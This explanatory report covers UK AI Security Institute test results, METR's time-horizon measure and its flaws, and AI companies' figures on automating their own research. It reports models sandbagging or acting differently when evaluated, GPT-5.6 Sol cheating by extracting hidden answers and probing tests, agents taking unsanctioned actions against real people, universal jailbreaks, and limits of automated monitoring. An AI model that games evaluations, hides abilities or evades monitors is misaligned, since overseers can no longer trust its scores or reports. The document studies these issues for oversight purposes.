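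Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is less clear. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision to the White House request. British officials had earlier suspected that American technology companies were turning protectionist. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, told a parliamentary committee only that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to the model. An American official told Politico that the policy was to review every new frontier model first. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so either the American review came quickly or officials did not apply the policy evenly.

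On 12 October LBC, citing The Telegraph, reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan confirmed the same day that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He did not treat the matter as settled, and said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

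Losing access to models would also distort a regular report. The institute's charts plot the best result any tested model has achieved so far. If the strongest new model is missing, the line stays flat, and readers see a pause in progress that did not happen.

### What the Trends Report measured

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025.

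**Cyber.** The testers gave models hacking problems, sorted into four levels by the experience a person would need to solve them. At apprentice level, which means one to three years of professional experience, the success rate rose from under 9% in late 2023 to an average of 50% for the best models in 2025. That year a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, which would typically require more than ten years' experience. The comparison with humans is fairly loose, because experts only estimated how long each task would take a person, and the report gives no scores for human apprentices on the same problems.

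The models did much worse in a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker must complete a long sequence of steps. The report gives results for the first three of nine stages. Models increasingly completed the easiest of these, but their success rates on the other two remained low.

**Biology and chemistry.** The human baseline is firmer here because people with PhDs or equivalent experience answered the same questions as the models. Each subject had more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best model exceeded the biology baseline by about 60% in relative terms, which implies a score of about 61%.

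The institute also asked models to write protocols (step-by-step instructions for laboratory work). An AI grader scored each protocol out of ten for feasibility, and staff checked selected ones in a real laboratory. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. In a separate study, non-experts used either a frontier model or the internet alone to write a protocol for a procedure involving viruses. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for the group with the model, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Success rates differ by less than odds do. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54% of the group with the model succeeded.

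On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts, who averaged 44% in biology. The report includes less about the ability to carry out experiments, which is different from the ability to advise on them. It mentions internal studies in which novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, but gives no success rates.

**Autonomy.** On software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, again by experts' estimates, the success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. The institute also tested skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power and passing a financial company's identity checks. On 11 such tests, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. These tests had no human baseline, which matters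 little because the concern is whether a model can do this at all. The models were best at the early steps, such as obtaining money, and struggled to copy themselves to a new machine and stay there. The institute warns that the tests are simplified versions of real conditions.

**Safeguards.** The institute measured how long its specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. They found one for every system they tested. For requests about biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later, which is the 40-fold difference the report cites.

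The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented this comparison as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The report itself limits the comparison to two systems in one of the best-defended categories, and says that basic, widely available methods still worked against some other recent systems. It also found almost no link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with differences in capability explaining less than 10% of the variation.

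**Influence on people and society.** The institute measured how far people's political views shifted after they talked to a model, compared with a control group. Models trained with more compute were more persuasive, and training them specifically to persuade increased the effect further. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

The institute's work on elections was more reassuring. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had researched election topics with AI in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, talking to a model increased belief in true information and reduced belief in false information about as much as searching the internet did. The institute notes that other studies have reached different conclusions.

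It also surveyed 2,028 people and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. These figures don't show whether the practice harms anyone.

### What the report left out

The report does not name the tested models or their developers. The institute says it wanted to show trends, not compare developers, and anonymity probably also helps it keep their cooperation. But readers cannot tell whose safeguards failed in ten minutes, which a hospital or bank choosing a model might want to know. Outsiders also cannot easily check the results, because the biology and chemistry questions are private and the institute withheld details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

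Keeping the tests secret is much easier to defend than keeping the models' names secret. Publishing a dangerous task could help somebody carry it out, and publishing test questions lets developers train on them. Naming the model that failed an undisclosed test carries less risk, especially if the developer has had time to fix the problem.

The institute does name models in its shorter reports, such as its spring 2026 evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July it compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models, and its summary puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI estimated that the same DeepSeek model was about eight months behind, but it also tested abilities other than hacking.

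The Trends Report promised "regular editions", and the ministry said it was becoming a regular publication. In late November 2026, more than 11 months later, the institute's list of publications still showed no second edition, though it can't be called late because neither promise came with a date. The institute had published dozens of posts on particular subjects in the meantime, but a legislator who wanted an up-to-date picture across all the domains would have had to assemble it from those posts.

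### The doubling time for hacking tasks

The press release highlighted an estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute has since revised this estimate sharply.

| Date of estimate | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, published in December | Doubling every 8 months | Tasks that models complete 50% or 80% of the time |
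| February 2026, published in May | Doubling every 4.7 months | 80% success, progress since late 2024, at most 2.5 million tokens per task |
| May 2026 | No new doubling time | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceed both earlier trends |

The difference compounds quickly. If a model can reliably complete one-hour tasks today and the doubling time is eight months, its successors would complete tasks of about 2.8 hours after one year and eight hours after two. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, they would complete tasks of 5.9 hours after one year and about 34 hours after two. A hospital planning its computer security for the next two years would face a very different threat depending on which doubling time holds.

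Part of the revision may come from the choice of period. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step first appeared, whereas the chart in the Trends Report starts in 2023. Leaving out the slower early years shortens the doubling time even if nothing has changed recently. But the choice of period doesn't explain the whole upward revision, because the institute had already called eight months an upper bound and the next models did better than both trends predicted.

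By May the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the models' limits. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours. The institute could still calculate a result only because it limited how much text the models could process on each task. Without the limit, they succeeded so often that it could not find the task length at which they began to fail. The institute said it did not know whether the two models were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump. METR's separate tests of software tasks suggested a similar pace, with a doubling time of about 4.2 months.

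Results on the cyber ranges went out of date just as fast, so a reader who relied on the annual report would have missed the changes. In December 2025 the institute reported low success rates beyond the first stage of one range. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May, Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts, and an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten. In the institute's first evaluation, weeks earlier, the model could not complete the industrial range.

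### The test solved at first use

The institute responded by building Zero Energy, a much harder simulated company network that took five months to make. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its defences. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weaknesses planted along a route for the attacker to find. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

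On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of the target systems in its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

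"We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete told The Guardian, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute's staff underestimated what models would do within months, even though they see models before almost anyone else in government.

The test has serious limitations, most of which the institute stated itself. It used versions of the models without their normal safeguards. No human defenders watched the network, and the testers switched off one set of protections for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended, though the models had no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*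 quotes the institute's plan to correct this mistake and to test attacks from outside and inside the network.

The Jakarta Post reported that the institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is only partly fair, since more computing power or better tools might have improved the models' performance, but the set-up mistake and the missing defenders made the task easier. The results support the comparison between models better than the claim about real networks, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. The Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up and told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

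### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

The institute has less evidence on oversight than on hacking. For the Trends Report, it tested two ways of detecting when a model deliberately does badly on a test, which could hide a dangerous ability. The first uses the model's answers and written reasoning, and the second uses signs of deception in its internal activity. In small models, the first method became less accurate as tasks got harder, while the second remained largely accurate. When the institute tried both on a larger model doing a more complex task, both became less accurate and sometimes failed to distinguish genuine mistakes from deliberate ones.

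According to the report, more capable models may also be able to do complicated work while writing down fewer intermediate steps, which would leave monitors less to read. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model stating an intention to underperform, though a few detected that they were being evaluated and acted differently. The search would have missed a model that had learned to keep such intentions out of its written reasoning.

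In May 2026 the institute published a separate report on how oversight might deteriorate as models improve. In July it announced that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. It also disclosed that, during one of its own tests, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. These findings give good reason to expect monitoring to become harder, but they do not show how fast this is happening. A future edition of the Trends Report could help answer that by tracking how well the same monitoring methods work on each new generation of models.

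### The letter to the prime minister

The institute gave its strongest warning in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. De Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell dated the letter 29 November, and the institute published it the next day at Burnham's request. They wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but said they were still highly uncertain. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

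Two trends supported the warning: the shrinking doubling time for hacking tasks, and developers' growing use of AI to build their next models, for which outsiders depend heavily on the companies' own figures. The directors said this had brought "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, a lot closer in recent months, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

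The institute measured the first trend, but the conclusion about control is a judgement that combines measurements with company information and expectations about future models. It deserves weight because of who made it, but it is not a test result. The directors were open about this, and Burnham kept their words about uncertainty when he quoted the passage to a parliamentary committee.

Burnham's response relied mostly on diplomacy. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for it:

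- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and intervene;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI does good, with safeguards against misuse.

The second and third principles resemble duties that already exist in California, Illinois and the EU. An international agreement would help countries such as Australia most, since Australia had no right to be told about the Medicare breach. In October, the institute published its views on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently needed. It is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The government has not said whether the standards would be binding.

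American support is the obvious difficulty. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in September, shortly after Burnham called for a single set of global standards. Timing is another difficulty, as Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027.

He created a cabinet committee on AI at home and offered the institute's expertise to other governments. His office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier models, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much would go to the institute. A cybersecurity bill would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government would therefore learn more about the victims of AI-assisted attacks than about the models used in them. None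 of the announced measures gives the institute a right to test models.

### Expertise without guaranteed access

Britain has a team that can design a realistic attack, test several models on it and explain the results, but the team depends on the consent of developers and, as became clear in September, of the American government. The European Commission is in almost the opposite position, with legal powers that exceed its ability to test models.

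A statute would fix only part of this. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, suggests that Britain make transparency a condition of operating there. This would give the government some leverage over companies that want British customers, but much less over a developer that kept a model for internal use or gave it only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. A British statute also could not override an American export-control order like the one of June 2026, and a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably obey its own.

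Because it depends on developers' consent, the institute could also be reluctant to publish bad news. The record so far is fairly encouraging. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It was still able to test GPT-6.2 Astra afterwards, and it published results that were unflattering to OpenAI. It also disclosed its own testing incident, which is further evidence of candour. But other developers may be less tolerant than OpenAI, and outsiders cannot know how many findings the institute chose not to publish.

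Publication also depends on decisions inside government. In February the institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months but kept the estimate internal, so the public figure stayed at eight months for about three more months. The institute may have needed that time to check its work. The letter of 29 November became public within a day because the prime minister wanted it published, and it supported a policy he was announcing that afternoon. There is no evidence that ministers have suppressed a finding, but a minister who disliked such a letter could have left it unpublished.

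Parliament has had limited success supervising the institute. In July the Business and Trade Committee asked for a meeting to inform an inquiry into AI and work. In Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair complained on 7 September that the request had gone unconfirmed until that week, and that the institute had then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

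## METR's time horizon and the limits of measurement

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The UK institute's doubling times for hacking tasks use the same idea.

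An official agency might want to adopt METR's time horizon, because legislators can understand a number of hours more easily than a benchmark score. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart and AI companies competing for higher scores. But in 2026 the best models became too capable for the underlying tests to measure well, and an agency that published only the headline number would have misled its readers.

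### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person a few seconds and others more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the work as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

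METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give five. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which is an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. The formula that METR (2026) published in March is equivalent to this one:

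**odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β**

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, t is the length of the task, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's results.

Suppose a model passes eight of ten attempts at one-hour tasks and five of ten attempts at 16-hour tasks.

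- At 16 hours it succeeds half the time, so h is 16 hours.
- At one hour its odds are 8 to 2, or 4. The formula gives 16^β = 4, so β is 0.5.
- At an 80% success rate the odds are also 4, so the 80% time horizon is one hour.

The same model therefore has a horizon of 16 hours or one hour, depending on the success rate required. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes an estimate that companies need a success rate of between 95% and 99.9% before they can send AI work straight to customers. METR cannot measure horizons at such rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, according to a January note by METR (2026), and METR's whole collection was smaller than that at the time.

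People often misread the figure in other ways. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 16 hours. The figure also does not apply to other kinds of work. The January note puts horizons for visual computer tasks 40 to 100 times lower than those for software, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

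The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that can differ greatly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the tests ran out

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Progress since 2023 also appeared faster on the new collection, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165.

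Within a few weeks, the enlarged collection of tasks was too easy to measure the best models well. METR estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. In a progress report that month, METR (2026) called the tasks "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do most of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that to find a model's upper limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. Nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the estimate was too high.

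The example above shows that when a test has few long tasks, luck on one or two of them can change the estimated horizon considerably. If our model passed six of ten attempts at 16-hour tasks instead of five, its horizon would rise from 16 hours to about 50. If it passed four, its horizon would fall to about eight and a half hours.

On 3 March METR corrected an error in its software, which had been penalising steep curves. This made every curve slightly too flat and overstated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

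METR then tried other reasonable ways of fitting the curve, and some lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 35%. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this change improved its record. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, which moved the point where it crosses 50% success out to longer tasks.

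In May METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the next month, the problem was cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would score it. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

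METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Ignoring those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would think METR's own tests had established it.

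METR published its next update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

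These tasks test something important that automatic scoring misses. They also add a new source of error, because the result depends on who judges the work.

### Which faults raise a score and which lower it

Leaked tests raise scores, because a model trained on the answers can repeat them without having the skill being tested. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left them out, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes.

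METR found little evidence of a leak, although the gap between Opus 4.6's public and private scores looks like the result of one. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Most of the difference came from a few optimisation problems, a type of work Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at. METR suspects the large drop mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the score. An agency should therefore treat a gap between public and private scores as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a leak.

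**Broken tasks** can bias a score in either direction. Confusing instructions or a scorer that rejects correct answers make a model look worse, while a loophole makes it look better. When METR revised its collection in January, it removed 15 of the original tasks and changed 53, together 40% of the collection. Some changes only updated the human time, but METR said it had generally removed or changed tasks because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. METR is more careful with its tests than most, so an agency should expect to find faults in its own tests.

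Scores fall when testers put **too little effort** into giving a model suitable instructions, tools and enough computation. METR compared its old testing software with Inspect, the UK institute's tool, on the same tasks. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with Inspect. OpenAI's o3 also did significantly better with the old software, although most other differences were small. Limiting how much text a model may process also lowers scores, so the UK institute's May figures for hacking, which depended on such a limit, probably understated what the models could do.

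A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. A model could fail on purpose, which would lower its capability score, and the UK institute has looked for models that do this. A model could also behave better than usual, which would make it look safer than it is.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could catch worse behaviour too. But it warned that a future model with a cleaner record might only have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

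METR's tasks are tidier than real projects, which often have vague goals and require dealing with other people. This tidiness raises models' scores and contributes to the evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues describe. METR found that models did much worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark results with figures that AI companies have released about their own work. He calculates that AI agents have an 80% horizon of about nine minutes on real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

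Some of this gap may exist because the two sides time people differently. METR measures how long a task takes someone new to a project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold adjustment, benchmark estimates would still be three or four times too long.

The choice of success rate also matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This implies a 50% horizon of very roughly two hours on real work, far longer than 16 minutes.

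An agency cannot assume that all these errors cancel out. Errors in the human times, for example, inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks that appear longest are more likely than others to have been overestimated. METR thinks 80% of its expert estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. Its rough correction would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the right cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

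### What an agency should disclose

If an agency keeps its tasks secret, as the UK institute does with some of its own, a second body should confidentially check them for faults. The agency can also publish a few old tasks to show readers what the tests involve.

For each result, the agency should state how much computation, money and staff time it spent drawing out the model's ability. Publishing results at two budgets would be better still. If a model passes 40% of tasks at $10 per attempt and 60% at $100, readers can see that the lower figure was not the model's limit.

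Confidence intervals are essential, though they can make estimates look more certain than they are. METR's intervals account for uncertainty from its choice of tasks, but not for errors in the human completion times or for the choice of curve fitted to the data.

Replication means somebody else runs the tests again, preferably with different tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR, so it is not a replication, and its agreement with METR is no extra evidence.

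*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checks the statistics by recalculating the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible method. Fithian found that, for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. A rise in a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Fithian recommends publishing plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty.

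His analysis cannot detect faults in the tasks themselves, because that requires a second set of tests. The UK institute's hacking tests are the closest thing to one, and they show a similar doubling time, which makes it less likely that faults in one set of tasks explain the fast pace.

If an agency had used METR's June result for GPT-5.6 Sol in an official report, it would have needed to publish at least the following.

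| Item | Entry for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 11.3 hours at 50% success, counting detected cheating as failure |
| 95% interval | 5 to 40 hours, excluding errors in human times and the choice of curve |
| Other estimates | 71 hours if cheating is left out; more than 270 if it counts as success |
| Tasks | 228, mostly in software; 31 of eight hours or more, of which people were timed on five |
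| Upper limit | Results above 16 hours are unreliable |
| Effort | Attempts per task, testing software and limits on computation |
| Developer's role | OpenAI supplied access and other scores, and could legally block conclusions that depended on confidential information |
| Overall judgement | Not a robust measurement of the model's capabilities |

METR says OpenAI's review of the evaluation did not change METR's conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A public agency with a legal right to publish would not need to give this warning.

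The agency should also list the important models it has not tested. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and involves about 1,000 runs. METR does not measure every model. In a September copy of its chart, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a result.

### Are such figures better than none?

The case for publishing time horizons is strongest for changes over several years. METR's January figures are 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is about six and a half doublings in 32 months, or one every five months. If the figure for Opus 4.5 were twice as high as it should be, the doubling time would still be about six months, so a large error in one model's score would hardly change the conclusion that progress was fast.

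Figures also let people check their forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, and the interval around it was too wide for the estimate alone to settle whether her forecast was too low. But she needed a common measure to make a forecast precise enough to be proved wrong.

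Critics answer that a precise-looking number can be worse than admitting ignorance. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the tasks are artificial and that the people METR timed were a small, unrepresentative group. He also points out that no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks METR should have considered making this its main result.

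Critics also reply to the argument from long trends that an error changes the doubling time if it grows from model to model, though not if it stays the same for every model. METR acknowledges in its January note that a consistent mistake in its estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. AI companies also train their models extensively on work that a computer can grade, and as they do more of this, scores on METR's older tasks could rise faster than the models' usefulness at work.

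METR's figures are good evidence that models have improved quickly at well-defined software tasks, and OpenAI's internal figures also show improvement on real work, though at a much lower level. Witkin therefore goes too far when he says it is hard to find anything of substance in METR's figures. His criticism is fair when people use the chart to predict mass unemployment or to rank two recent models. METR itself says in a note that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

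The figures would be least suitable as a legal trigger. Suppose a law imposed extra duties on any model with a horizon above 40 hours. METR's standard method put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, partly because the model cheated, so the law would not have covered it. It would have been covered if the 71-hour estimate had been used.

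## Company figures on the automation of AI research

METR and other outside testers can measure what a model does on a set of tasks, but not how much it speeds up the company that built it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, makes the same point about public benchmarks and concludes that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published figures on AI R&D automation, the share of the work of building AI systems that is done by AI. Such figures contributed to the warning that the UK institute's directors sent to the prime minister in November.

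A monitoring law needs figures on the automation of AI research because automation could speed up AI progress through several generations of models before the public sees any of them. At its limit, this automation would become full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic says might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI.

Automated research would also make compute thresholds outdated sooner. Barnett cites estimates that better methods already reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that could do AI research might raise this rate just by running, without a large training run that officials could count.

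Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, explain that automating AI research might speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, because progress on safety is harder to measure. It might also leave fewer people who know the work well enough to catch mistakes. But AI agents leave detailed logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's.

### Anthropic's index

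Anthropic released its figures on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rated its research and development work on a scale from Epoch that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The upper levels matter most here, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes them as follows:

- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
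- **AL4, "leads":** AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.
- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without a human.

In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated on at least another 64% without leading it. Anthropic found no work at AL5 in any area it measured.

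Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI judge AI-generated work. A model that rates too generously could inflate the share of work that Claude leads. This probably does not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but it is a reason not to treat the 26% as precise. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, notes that other companies could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it.

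A human supervises all the work that Claude "leads", but people see very few of the individual actions. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An online monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second system checked transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, which passed about 50 of those to a person.

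One flagged transcript in 2,000 therefore reached a human. That may be reasonable if most flags are false alarms, and supervisors can also check the finished work. But oversight then depends heavily on the automated monitors, and the number of actions they block does not show how many bad ones they miss. To help estimate this, Chan and colleagues propose that staff tell a model to sabotage experiments in a controlled copy of the company's systems, then report the percentage of attempts that the monitors caught.

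Anthropic also disclosed that about 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety work in one sample week in July. For research carried out by AI, the share was about 12%. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* explains that these figures are conservative, because when compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work.

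### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's main figure is that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The company counted every eight hours of agent running time as one workday. An agent that runs for 24 hours therefore counts as three workdays, and one agent running around the clock for each researcher would produce a figure of about three. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

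By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices the company charges customers. Agents were writing code, monitoring training runs and giving technical help, but very little of their output was high-level planning. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

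### Why automating most of the work may not speed it up much

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of that work ten times faster. That part now takes eight days, and the other 20 days of work are unchanged. The whole project takes 28 days, so it is only about 3.6 times faster.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then:

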